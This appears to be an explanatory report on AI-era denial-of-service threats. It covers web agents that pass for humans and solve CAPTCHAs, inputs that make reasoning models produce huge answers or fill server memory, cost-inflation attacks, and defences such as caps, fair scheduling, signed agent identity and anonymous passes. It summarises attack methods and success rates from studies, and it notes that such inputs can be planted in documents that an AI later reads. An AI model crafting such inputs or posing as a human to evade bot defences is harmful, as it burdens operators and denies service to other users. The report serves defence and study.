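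The studies provide firm evidence that agents can get past filters. Two ordinary products passed all nine defences Fayolle and colleagues tried, and DarkAgent passed most of the commercial defences in its tests. There is only partial evidence that agents statistically resemble people. DarkAgent's individual movements and keystrokes are fairly close to a person's, but its timing over a whole session is less convincing, and the human samples are small. The most important claim for this attack, that agents can pass for people across tens of thousands of simultaneous sessions, is unsupported because none of the studies tested that many.

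Fayolle and colleagues note that web agents cost more to run than older bots because they need advanced models and full browsers. They think this currently limits large-scale use to well-resourced groups, but they expect the agents to become cheaper and more capable.

Slow agents would raise the number of sessions an attacker needs. In the earlier example, an attacker who sent one request every five seconds in each session needed 20,000 sessions to use up a website's spare capacity. One of the phone agents that Zhu and colleagues recorded typically paused for 50 to 80 seconds between actions. If each action produced one request, an attacker using that agent would need 200,000 to 320,000 sessions. Another agent paused for only five to ten seconds, so an attacker using it would need 20,000 to 40,000.

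Finding suitable network addresses may be easier now than it was for the botnet owners of the 2010s. Two of the cloud-based agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested visited from more than 30 networks each, using home internet connections in the United States. A reputation service flagged at most about 2% of their addresses as abusive. A commercial service can therefore supply varied addresses that are rarely flagged for a few visits at a time, but the test doesn't show that anyone could obtain enough of them for an attack, or match the networks that a particular site's customers use.

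A large attack would also give defenders more to study. Several detectors in these experiments recovered once their makers retrained them on the new behaviour. A site under attack wouldn't have neatly labelled examples, but it could compare the surge with its ordinary traffic and look for patterns of behaviour that had suddenly become common.

### Evidence from real websites

Most published figures on bot traffic come from companies that sell protection against bots and so have a commercial interest in making the problem look large. Fayolle and colleagues use data from two such companies, Cloudflare and Thales, to put bots at between 30% and 50% of web traffic and harmful bots at about 14%. Wang and colleagues cite an industry figure of 51% for bots in 2024 and say that up to 37% of bot traffic is malicious, which would be up to about 19% of all traffic. They also cite Cloudflare's finding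 that AI bots accounted for 8.7% of traffic to web pages in 2025.

These percentages are almost useless for measuring imitation crowds, because they include search engines, crawlers that collect training data, and assistants that fetch a page when a user asks a question. Many of these programs identify themselves as bots. A company can also count only the bots it recognises, so it would count any automated visitor that passed for a person as human.

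Fayolle and colleagues report that AI crawlers collecting training data sometimes return to the same pages several times a day and can cause outages by accident. But these crawlers don't behave like human visitors.

Zhu and colleagues describe how platforms responded when Doubao, an AI assistant for phones, began to carry out tasks across several apps for real users. WeChat and other platforms restricted many users' accounts after the assistant's activity triggered their security measures. The platforms could evidently recognise at least some of these sessions, although the sessions were not meant to overload anything.

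There is no known documented case of an outage caused by AI-driven sessions posing as people, or of a botnet whose machines ran web agents, and none of the 2026 studies reports one. The 2018 scenario has come true only in part. Individual agents can now navigate a website and get past its filters, but no one has shown that a large group of them can overwhelm a service. Such an attack might have happened without being recognised. Attackers may also have had little reason to try, because cruder, far cheaper attacks still take down many websites.

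## Overloading an AI model with few requests

An attacker who imitates people needs a huge number of fake visitors to overload an ordinary website, because each one sends requests slowly and each request takes little work to answer. An AI service is an easier target because one question can take hundreds of times as much work to answer as another of the same length. An attacker who sends resource-exhaustion inputs, which require far more computation than normal requests, may be able to overload the service with far fewer fake visitors.

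*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) compares this kind of attack with an older one, in which an attacker gives a program a search pattern that takes extremely long to match. In both cases a single well-formed request of ordinary size does the damage, so it often gets past filters that look for too many requests or oversized ones.

### Why some answers cost more than others

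A language model processes the whole question at once but has to run again for every token of the answer. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the computation needed for an answer grows roughly in proportion to its length. An answer of 20,000 tokens therefore takes about 40 times as much computation as one of 500, even if the two questions are equally short.

A language model keeps adding tokens to its answer until it produces a special token that marks the end or reaches the provider's limit, so the length is not fixed in advance. Naming a capital city takes a few tokens, while describing that city's history may take thousands. The range is even wider for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A difficult question can lead to thousands of tokens of reasoning even if the final answer is a single number.

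Long answers also take up memory. For every token so far, the server stores some intermediate results in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the next token. The cache grows until the answer ends, and customers share this memory as well as the processors.

### A small crowd at a human pace

Suppose a service can produce 1,000,000 tokens a second and normally produces 600,000. An attacker has to consume another 400,000 a second to use up the spare capacity. A session that sends one question a minute and receives a 500-token answer uses about 8.3 tokens a second, so the attacker needs 48,000 sessions. If each answer is 20,000 tokens long, a session uses about 333 tokens a second, so the attacker needs only 1,200 sessions.

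A person could easily ask one question a minute. Keeping to this pace barely weakens an attack on an AI service, unlike one on an ordinary website, because the load comes from generating the answers.

An operator who only counts requests would also find it hard to notice the 1,200 sessions. If normal users receive 500-token answers, together they send 72,000 requests a minute. The 1,200 sessions would raise that number by less than 2%, compared with two-thirds for the 48,000 sessions.

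The figure of 1,200 sessions is somewhat low because it assumes that each session can have several answers running at once. If the service writes each answer at 100 tokens a second, a 20,000-token answer takes more than three minutes, so a session that asks a new question every minute has three or four answers running at once. A session that waits for each answer to end draws at most 100 tokens a second, so the attacker would need 4,000 sessions, which is still only a twelfth of 48,000.

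Longer answers let an attacker overload a model with fewer sessions, but not with fewer tokens. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 per million output tokens, at which 400,000 tokens a second cost $2,160 an hour regardless of the number of sessions. An attacker with paid API accounts therefore saves only on accounts. On a free chat service or a flat-rate subscription, the extra tokens cost the attacker nothing, and the accounts are most of the expense.

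Long answers can also reveal an attacker. If only 2% of real users ever get answers of 20,000 tokens, the provider can stop the attack by refusing to generate answers that long, without affecting the other 98%. This works less well if long answers are common. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, when nobody was attacking it, used an average of 240 tokens on school arithmetic problems and 5,980 on tasks in a computer terminal. A provider whose customers use its model for terminal tasks can't treat a long answer as suspicious.

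### From sponge examples to endless reasoning

In 2021, before chatbots became popular, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs that maximise the energy or time a model needs. These inputs raised the energy use and delay of real translation services by up to 6,000 times, according to *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Some of these attacks work by leaving few zeros inside the model. Gu and colleagues explain that certain processors skip calculations that involve zeros, so these inputs make them do more calculations.

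Later attacks on language models tried to delay the token that marks the end of an answer. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which inputs make that token unlikely, but commercial providers don't share copies. Miao and colleagues add that one unexpected token can make a long answer revert to the model's normal output.

Reasoning models are easier to overload because they often write at great length when a question makes no sense. Wang, Cao and colleagues altered ordinary mathematics problems so that the facts no longer fitted the question, and used a program to select the versions that produced the longest reasoning with the most signs of hesitation. They used only text access and about 60 queries per model. DeepSeek-R1's average answer to competition problems grew from 355 tokens to 8,817, about 25 times as long. The paper's headline figure of 26.1 compares the longest answers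 instead of the averages.

The increase in output varied among the other three models. OpenAI's o3 wrote 14 times as much as normal on simple word problems but only four times as much on competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1.3 times as much on the simple problems and about four times as much on the competition problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking wrote between about four and nine times as much, depending on the problems.

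A simple attack can produce much of the effect. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,323 tokens on competition problems that were each just missing a necessary fact. Real users often leave out necessary facts too, so blocking confusing questions would turn many of them away.

Wang, Cao and colleagues also developed inputs on a small open model and tried them on the four larger models. Answers to simple word problems became 2.3 to 8.1 times as long. An attacker could therefore do most of the preparation without sending the commercial provider many odd questions. The experiments measured only answer length, not server load.

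Chatter Attack, which Miao and colleagues described in November 2026, adds a short text to a question. The text leads the model to begin its reasoning with doubt and to keep returning to that doubt. With full access to a seven-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the attack increased the average length of an answer to a school arithmetic problem from 424 tokens to 13,346, a factor of 31.5. A version that works without access to the model's internals increased length by a factor of 18.5. With full access, the attack made two larger open models, QwQ-32b and gpt-oss-20b, write 3.3 and 7.8 times as much as normal on the same problems.

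The gains on commercial services were smaller. Inputs that Miao and colleagues developed on the open models raised the average length of arithmetic answers from 854 tokens to 1,060 on DeepSeek-R1 and from 363 to 798 on o3. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the version for outsiders raised the average from 240 to 2,860 on arithmetic and by 2.6 to 3.2 times on three sets of harder tasks. The method is also less effective on models that don't write out their reasoning.

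For overloading a service, the number of tokens a request uses matters more than the factor by which an attack increases it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 5,980 tokens on an ordinary terminal job, more than twice as many as on an arithmetic problem under attack. An attacker might therefore do quite well by sending difficult but genuine work. Li and colleagues tested hard, open-ended questions for comparison and found that some models gave long answers but others did not.

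### What other users notice

A long answer costs the provider money, but it harms other users only if it delays them. Gu and colleagues complain that most studies measure the extra work a model does but don't examine when the surrounding system fails. The point of failure depends partly on how much spare capacity the system has, whether a limit cuts the work short, whether unfinished work piles up, and which resources users share.

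Li and colleagues tested ThinkTrap, published in December 2025, on both models and servers. They used eight models, ranging from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, with only text access. A program searched for short inputs that produced long answers. For four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a search using 10,000 tokens was enough to find an input that produced an answer of about 4,096 tokens, the maximum in the test. The other models took up to 100,000 tokens. The search cost about ten cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

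Li and colleagues then attacked their own server, which ran a small model on four consumer graphics cards. They sent ten requests a minute, and each kept the server working for about four minutes, so around 40 were soon running at once. After about 80 requests, the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. On a larger private server with 16 processors, five requests a minute made responses take up to 100 times as long and cut output to as little as 1% of normal.

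These servers were tiny compared with a commercial provider's. Li and colleagues sent commercial services only a limited number of trial queries, to avoid disrupting them, so the slowdowns are weak evidence of how many requests it would take to overload ChatGPT or Gemini. The team's inputs also transferred poorly. Inputs made for one model mostly caused other models, even those in the same family, to generate fewer than 800 tokens, though they worked better on models trained on the same examples. The broken mathematics problems probably transferred better because they exploit a tendency common to many reasoning models.

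Wang, Fan and colleagues doubted that long answers alone would delay other users much on modern software. Older systems processed requests in fixed groups, so a new request had to wait until the longest answer in the group ended. Modern systems use continuous batching, which lets the server replace a finished request with a waiting one after each token. A very long answer then occupies one place in the group while the server processes other users' requests in the rest.

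Wang, Fan and colleagues calculated how much protection this gives. Suppose the server processes B requests together and takes time T to process the attacker's question. As long as the server has free memory and is not too close to full load,

extra average wait before another user's answer begins ≤ T / B

The formula does not include the length of the attacker's answer. With 16 places and a question that takes a tenth of a second to process, the extra wait is at most about six milliseconds. In an experiment with 16 places, an earlier long-answer attack made up between half and three-quarters of all requests, but other users waited only about 3% to 6% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer.

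This protection disappears when the key-value cache is full. If the server admits requests strictly in order of arrival, a request that needs more memory than is free delays every request behind it, including short ones that would fit. The server may also have to suspend answers it has begun and spend time restoring them later. In February 2026, Wang, Fan and colleagues presented an attack that fills the cache and then adds just enough work to keep it full. The attacker judges how full the cache is from how fast answers arrive.

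They tested the attack on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, with three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Plain-text inputs raised the average wait for the first token about 75-fold on one model, from 0.15 to 11 seconds, and about 742-fold on another, from 0.13 to 98 seconds. Each test cost less than a dollar in tokens at the assumed prices. The attack was up to 40% cheaper when normal traffic was heavy, because other users had already filled part of the memory.

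The same experiments suggest that older attacks are more harmful than Wang, Fan and colleagues imply. On the third model, an older attack that ignores the server's state raised the wait from 0.08 to 13 seconds, while the new attack with plain-text inputs raised it to only 5 seconds. Long answers can evidently delay other users if enough answers accumulate to fill the memory. Full memory also caused the failures on Li and colleagues' server.

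The attacker in these tests had only a customer's access, but needed a similar server to learn how speed relates to memory use. The target used default settings with no memory limit for individual customers. Spreading the model over eight processors made the attack ineffective because there was too much memory to fill. A large provider also divides its traffic among many servers. To cause a general outage, an attacker would have to fill the memory of many servers at once, and nobody has shown how much that would take.

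Chatter Attack had a milder effect on a server. Miao and colleagues sent 20 requests a minute, two of which were attacks. The wait for the first token doubled or tripled, and output fell from about 80 tokens a second to below 60. In a related test, the average wait rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, an increase no human user would notice, and the cache was only 17% full. This lighter test shows that a large relative slowdown can be far from an outage, although heavier attacks congested the server badly.

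### When the service stays up and the owner pays

Many companies rent a model from a provider and let their own visitors use it for free, as the travel company does with its booking assistant. If the provider has enough capacity, an attack on the assistant may not delay anyone, but the company still pays for the attacker's requests. OWASP calls this "denial of wallet" and lists it under unbounded consumption.

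If 1,200 sessions each draw 20,000 tokens a minute from such an assistant, they cost the company $2,160 an hour at $1.50 per million tokens, or almost $52,000 a day, and the provider might even profit from the attack. With 500-token answers, the same sessions would cost $54 an hour.

An attacker can run up a company's bill slowly, whereas causing an outage requires using up all the spare capacity at once. Two such sessions running for a month cost the company more than the whole crowd does in an hour, and they are much less likely to attract attention. The company can set a spending limit to avoid a ruinous bill, but its assistant then stops working once the attacker has used up the budget, so the attack still results in a denial of service.

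The attacker may not need to visit the service. Miao and colleagues point out that someone could put a resource-exhaustion input in a document or code repository that another person's AI system later reads. That person would then pay for the extra tokens the system produces.

### Attacks on AI providers

ChatGPT went down several times between 7 and 9 November 2023. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again* describes a partial outage of about two and a half hours on the first day and a major one the next morning. The Stack reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested interest in the company's new services was responsible. But on the evening of 8 November OpenAI blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals ChatGPT Is Being DDoS-ed*. Service returned to normal on 9 November.

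The group Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, citing OpenAI's alleged bias over the conflict in Israel. INCIBE's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that the group claimed to have used a botnet called SkyNet. OpenAI had not named a culprit when TechRadar reported the outages. One API user received a "too many requests" error, which Infosecurity Magazine considered consistent with an attack. Services also send that error to customers who exceed their rate limits, so it is weak evidence of the method.

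OpenAI's description fits a flood of traffic better than a small number of computationally demanding questions, which could overload a model without obviously changing the traffic. There is no public evidence that the attackers used human-like sessions or resource-exhaustion inputs. But the case shows how easily an operator can confuse an attack with a flash crowd. OpenAI at first mistook the November 2023 attack for a rush of real users. According to The Stack, its engineers had earlier mistaken the rush of real users at ChatGPT's launch for a denial-of-service attack.

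DeepSeek restricted new registrations in January 2025 and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. Its app had just become extremely popular, so it was also handling a surge of legitimate users. The company's description could refer to a flood of requests, inputs that take a lot of computation to process, or mass registration by bots, and it does not establish that the attackers imitated people.

Outages were common in 2026, but no major AI provider appears to have publicly blamed one on a denial-of-service attack. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had problems at around the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem and OpenAI a routing error, while SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Nobody had confirmed a common cause.

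The analytics company Ookla counted days on which users reported more than ten times as many problems as usual with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the total for the four services rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The increase is not evidence of attacks, because user reports don't show what caused the problems. But with so many disruptions, an attack using inputs that take a lot of computation could easily be mistaken for another technical fault. It also takes fewer malicious sessions to overload a service that is already short of capacity.

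## Keeping a service available when visitors cannot be told apart

An operator can defend a service against overload by recognising and blocking attackers, by requiring senders to use some of their own resources for each request, by limiting what any one user can consume, or by adding capacity. Research on AI-based defences has concentrated on recognising attackers. Apostu and colleagues found only a few studies that use AI to stop an attack after it is detected.

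### What a good detector gets wrong

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 human sessions and 20,000 attack sessions in a day. If its detector blocks 90% of attack sessions and has a false-positive rate of 2%, it will block 18,000 attack sessions and 20,000 human ones. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.2% for 90% of blocked sessions to be attacks.

Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the size of the attack. In a flood of a million attack sessions, the same detector blocks 900,000 of them along with 20,000 real people, which most operators would accept. If there are only 2,000 attack sessions, it blocks 1,800 of them and still blocks 20,000 people. Detection is therefore least useful against resource-exhaustion inputs, which do their damage with few sessions. Operators can reduce the harm to real visitors by blocking only while the service is overloaded, or by giving flagged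 visitors a test instead of blocking them.

### Puzzles that machines can solve

The usual test is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., June 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of puzzles across ten types, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 73.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 70%. All three companies have since released stronger models.

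Small models can solve CAPTCHAs well with training. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an open nine-billion-parameter model on 20 kinds of puzzle and raised its success rate from 11.4% to 71.7%. Three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2% on the same puzzles, and two human testers scored 94.1%. The untrained model failed mainly because it submitted an answer in only about a fifth of its attempts. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), a specially trained model similarly outperformed GPT-5.4, scoring 84.2% to 56.8%.

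Changing CAPTCHA puzzles may not stop automated solvers for long. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) describes a solver that combines a fast image detector with a slower general model and solved 85.4% of puzzles across 16 categories. Small changes to the images could reduce the detector's accuracy to zero, but the slower model could still solve the puzzles, and its answers were used to retrain the detector. In a simulated year of monthly changes, the solver recovered every time.

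Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of a powerful Claude model that spent so long looking for the odd shape out that the puzzle expired. But 爱范儿, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026) that GPT-6 passed all 48 levels of a game that parodies CAPTCHAs. An attacker doesn't need a perfect solver, because most sites allow several tries. *COGNITION* (2025) estimates that a solver that succeeds just over 40% of the time on one try will succeed more than 80% of the time within three.

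Suppose the service in the example gives one puzzle to each of its 38,000 flagged visitors instead of blocking them. At the rates from *CaptchaArena*, about 5,100 attack sessions and 1,200 people fail. This turns away far fewer people than blocking would, but three-quarters of the attack gets through. The puzzle also shuts out some people who cannot see the picture or control a mouse precisely.

Attackers can also pay someone else to solve the puzzles. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial solving services, which use software, human workers or both. All seven passed every trial of reCAPTCHA v2, Google's picture test, and the six that supported Cloudflare's Turnstile passed every trial of that. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $5.00 per 1,000 solutions. The attacker in the earlier website example, who had to start 240,000 sessions an hour, would pay between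 $24 and $1,200 an hour. Getting 1,200 sessions into an AI service would cost at most $6.

Solving services did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, which scores the visitor's browser and history instead of showing a puzzle, and passed 23% of the time on average. But when Ousat and colleagues ran two web agents in an ordinary Chrome browser with a long-used Google account, each passed at least 18 of 20 trials. Neither passed with a newly created account. An attacker therefore needs old accounts more than clever software, and a large attack would probably need many.

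A site can also check how the visitor solves a puzzle. When Song and colleagues required a plausible record of clicks and drags as well as the right answer, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 23.8% on the eight kinds of puzzle that supported this check, and the best model scored 45%. None of these models had been trained for the check, so an attacker who trained one for it might do better.

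### Making the sender pay

With proof of work, the visitor's device has to complete a calculation before the service answers. The service sends a random value, and the device looks for a number that, when combined with this value and put through a scrambling function, gives a result that starts with *k* binary zeros. The only known way to find such a number is trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, while the service can check the answer with a single calculation. Visitors don't have to identify themselves or prove that they are human.

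Suppose the calculation required to start a session takes one processor core two seconds, and a core costs three cents an hour to rent. Starting 240,000 sessions an hour then keeps about 133 cores busy, which costs the attacker $4 an hour. A botnet owner pays nothing, because the hijacked machines do the calculations. The calculation also delays people with old phones the most.

Proof of work is even less suitable for AI services. At $1.50 per million tokens, an answer of 20,000 tokens costs three cents. To make the sender spend the same amount, the service would have to keep one of the sender's processor cores busy for an hour. Even a 500-token answer would require 90 seconds of computation. The method works best against crude floods, in which each machine sends many requests and would have to complete a calculation for each.

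Payment can match the cost of an answer much more closely. If a provider charges per token, attackers have to pay for the capacity they use, although other customers may still find the service full. Attackers can weaken this defence by using stolen payment cards. Charging also excludes people who have no card or cannot afford the service, and it isn't an option for a company that wants to offer the public a free assistant.

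As a compromise, the service might require verified accounts, asking for a phone number or an identity document but charging nothing for ordinary use. This makes each account harder to obtain, but it helps little if the service doesn't limit how much each account can use.

### Limits for everyone

Suppose the AI service in the earlier example limits each account to 50,000 output tokens an hour. The attacker needs 400,000 tokens a second, or 1.44 billion an hour, and would therefore need 28,800 accounts instead of 1,200. The service can apply this limit without deciding which accounts are malicious. But a developer whose tasks take 5,980 tokens each, the average for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on terminal tasks, could complete only eight an hour.

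A cap on the length of each answer works in a similar way. With a limit of 4,000 tokens and one question a minute, the attacker needs 6,000 sessions instead of 1,200. But the cap would also cut off the developer's average task.

Gu and colleagues argue that caps have an important advantage over detectors. An attacker can keep adjusting an input until a detector misses it, but cannot reword it to make the answer exceed a limit that the server enforces. ReasoningBomb, an attack that makes reasoning models write at length, evaded three detectors between 98.4% and 99.8% of the time. Caps also restrict people with legitimate long requests, and how much they do so depends on the limit the operator chooses.

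The server has to enforce the limit on answer length while the model writes, because the model may not follow an instruction to be brief and an attacker may be able to override it. Training can also shorten reasoning, but it does not guarantee a maximum. Gu and colleagues cite a method that reduced the average on school arithmetic from 741 tokens to 225 with almost no loss of accuracy. A cap on answer length does not reduce the computation needed to process a very long question.

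Scheduling can protect other users without a fixed limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD³F*, describe a system that gives each user a separate queue and a reputation score. After each answer, the system compares the time, memory, processor use and text length with those of normal requests. Unusually demanding requests lower the user's score, and users with high scores go first. The score also sets the length at which the system starts pushing the model to finish:

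length limit = L_min + (S / S₀) × (L_max − L_min)

Here S is the user's score, S₀ is the score of a new user, L_max is the longest answer the service allows, and L_min is twice the average length. A new user can therefore receive an answer of the maximum length, while a user whose score has fallen to zero is limited to twice the average length.

In most tests under attack, the system completed more than four times as many requests per second for normal users as a server that handled requests in order of arrival, and more than twice as many as one that took users in turn. Without an attack, it took two-thirds longer than the order-of-arrival server to process the same work on one large model, Llama 70B. On the other five models, it took between 20% less time and 5% more.

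These were local simulations, and the main ones had only ten users. A new account starts with the standard score and an idle account gradually regains it, so an attacker with thousands of accounts could rotate among them. According to Gu and colleagues, no defence they reviewed offers comprehensive protection.

They also describe a test with many false identities, on a system in which small devices passed difficult inputs to a larger model in the cloud. Per-sender limits and priority for signed-in users protected those users but did not limit the total work that unverified senders could demand. With an overall limit on unverified requests, 99% of legitimate requests finished within 85 milliseconds, down from about 1.7 seconds, but the system rejected 52.1% of legitimate unverified requests, up from 2.8%.

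### Buying more capacity

Extra capacity helps against every kind of overload without turning anyone away. If the AI service doubles its capacity from one million to two million tokens a second, the attacker has to use up 1.4 million instead of 400,000, which takes 4,200 sessions instead of 1,200. The provider therefore has to double its processors to make the attacker open 3,000 more accounts.

A provider can rent the extra processors only during a surge, but the attack then causes a large bill instead of an outage. The provider can also switch to a smaller, cheaper model while the service is overloaded, so everyone still gets an answer, though some answers will be worse. Large providers can shift spare capacity between products and regions, but a small company may have no spare capacity.

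### Agents that visit for people

Many websites still try to block all bots and admit only people, but this policy is failing because some bots are now customers. Fortune (2026) reports that about a quarter of developers design their APIs mainly for AI agents, and that companies including Visa, Stripe and DoorDash have released tools for agents to use. A shop that blocks every agent loses the purchases those agents would have made.

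Sites can't safely admit visitors just because they give the name of a known AI agent, either. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an online marketplace where bots using a popular agent's name made 414,210 visits in one October week, trying stolen passwords on the sign-in page. Cequence, a security company that sells bot protection and supplied the figures, counted about two-thirds as many visits from genuine agents across five industries that week.

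Cequence also found a genuine agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. It signed in to a telephone company's website, checked bills and put devices in shopping carts, and its traffic grew to between 19,000 and 32,000 requests a day. A browser update revealed that the traffic was automated, because almost all of it switched to the new version within 48 hours, while the telephone company's human customers took about two weeks. The telephone company let the agent continue under monitoring because it was harmless.

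In both cases, the visitors' behavior was more informative than what they claimed to be. Pogorelec reports that Cequence advises judging the session and saving extra checks for sensitive steps such as payments. This works well against password thieves, whose sessions all fail at the sign-in page. It helps less against an attacker trying to overload the service, because that attacker's sessions can consist entirely of harmless browsing.

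### Signatures for agents

An agent can prove which company runs it by signing its requests. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes the main protocol for this. The company uses a private key to sign each request and publishes the matching public key on its own website. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid one, so a bot that copies an agent's name cannot forge its signature.

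Adoption of request signing is still patchy. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. Few of the agent's requests were signed by the end of that month. Until a company signs all of its agent's requests, a website can't treat an unsigned one as fake.

A signature identifies the company behind an agent, but not the customer who sent it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) points out that websites see only this intermediary, which may act for millions of people. If one of them attacks a site through the agent, the site may have to either tolerate the attack or block everyone who uses the agent. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Hashed User ID, a code that lets a site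 act against one account behind a shared agent. A site could also use the code to give each of the agent's customers a separate request allowance.

The code would be most useful as a common standard. A coalition whose members have not been named is taking agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Signatures help sites treat honest agents well, but they are voluntary, so a site that admits unsigned visitors needs another defense against them.

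### Who loses anonymity

If unsigned and unverified visitors get the worst service, people will come under pressure to identify themselves. Flanagan (2026) raises this concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asking after an IETF meeting why anyone wants to identify agents and what it means for the people they act for. Even if an agent identified a customer by a code instead of a name, sites that all received the same code could combine their records of that person.

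Another concern is who gets to run automated tools. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble (2026) defends automated access in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* because it supports useful tools for finding, preserving and analysing information. A large company can easily get websites to recognise its key, while a volunteer archive or a new search engine may struggle. The reCAPTCHA v3 results show how a defence can favour an established firm, since passing depended on having a long history with Google.

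One option is to let visitors prove that they belong to a group without revealing which member they are. A trusted issuer could check that someone is a real person who has not enrolled before, then give that person's device a limited number of single-use passes each day. A technique called a blind signature stops the issuer from recognising the passes later. The issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by *n*. The issuer chooses the numbers so that raising a value to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original value.

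1. The device picks a random pass number *m* and a random disguise *r*, and sends the issuer *m·rᵉ*.
2. The issuer raises this to the power *d* and returns the result, which equals *mᵈ·r*.
3. The device divides by *r* and keeps *mᵈ*, which is the issuer's signature on *m*.

A website can check the signature by raising it to the power *e*, and can refuse a pass that someone has already used. The issuer signs without seeing *m*, so it can't tell who used the pass, even if it compares records with the website. Real systems also scramble *m* first to prevent forgery. Privacy Pass, a protocol the IETF published in 2024, uses this kind of technique.

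An issuer can use the same method to vouch for good standing, for example by giving passes only to customers with no record of abuse. Either way, the service can limit each person's use without learning anyone's name. The attacker who needed 28,800 accounts would need passes from 28,800 people. A person could also give passes to an AI assistant, and the service would not need to know whether a human or a program was clicking.

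People can sell such passes, malware can steal them, and someone without the required documents may not get any. Blind signatures hide from issuers which websites people visit, but each website still has to decide which issuers to trust. If most websites accept only a few large issuers, those issuers will decide who can use much of the web.

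## What it means to copy a model, and when its parameters can be computed

Limiting how much each person can use a service also slows down anyone trying to copy the model behind it. The number of queries they need depends on what counts as a copy.

### Four kinds of copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish four goals, listed here from the hardest to the easiest:

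- Exact extraction: the copy has the same structure as the victim model and the same value for every weight.
- Functionally equivalent extraction: the copy gives the same output as the victim for every possible input, though its weights may differ.
- Fidelity extraction: the copy gives the same answers as the victim on inputs of a particular kind, such as those that customers typically send.
- Task accuracy extraction: the copy is right at least as often as the victim, whether or not the two agree on each question.

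An attacker cannot achieve exact extraction, which means recovering the model's original weights, from answers alone because many different sets of weights produce the same answers. For example, if one unit in a network multiplies a positive number by 2 and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, weights of 4 and 1.5 would give the same output. Reordering the network's units along with their weights would also leave the output unchanged. The most an attacker can hope for is functional equivalence, which means a copy that behaves identically to the original. Such a copy would be just as useful to a competitor.

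Functional equivalence is still a very strict standard, because it covers inputs that no customer would ever send. Jagielski and colleagues prove that part of a network's behaviour can be very hard to find through queries alone. They construct networks that output zero for all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so an attacker has to find that fraction by trial. If each pixel of an image can take 256 values, a network with only 12 hidden units can require on the order of four billion queries (256⁴) in the worst case. Even with the weights of both networks, checking whether they always agree is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

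Raising a copy's accuracy can lower its fidelity. Suppose the victim model answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly. A copy that gives the same 100 answers has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A copy that answers every question correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, because it doesn't repeat the victim's ten mistakes.

A competitor who wants to sell the copy cares about accuracy. Fidelity matters more to an attacker who wants to fool the original, for example by getting junk mail past a spam filter. This attacker can search the copy for mistakes in private and then try them on the original, which works only if both models make the same mistakes.

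A copy trained on the victim's answers rarely agrees with the victim on every input. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a model that classified pictures of clothing, using the same pictures and settings as the victim. The copies agreed with the victim on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered to fool the victim, and 60.2% of random noise. When the researchers also fixed the random choices made during training, agreement on ordinary pictures rose only to 93.7%, because the processors still introduced tiny differences.

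*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the maximum fidelity in this experiment. That isn't a general limit, because in another of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, copies trained on 4,000 of the victim's answers agreed with the victim on 97.6% of photographs of house numbers.

### Other things an attacker might take

An intruder who breaks into a provider's computers and downloads the weights file gets an exact copy of the parameters. This is data theft, and defenders can respond with ordinary security measures such as encryption and access controls. Those measures don't prevent extraction, because a customer who extracts a model never accesses the file.

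Some attacks lie in between. Jagielski and colleagues describe one that recovered a network's weights by measuring the power its processor used. The attacker needed access to the hardware, which a customer would not have.

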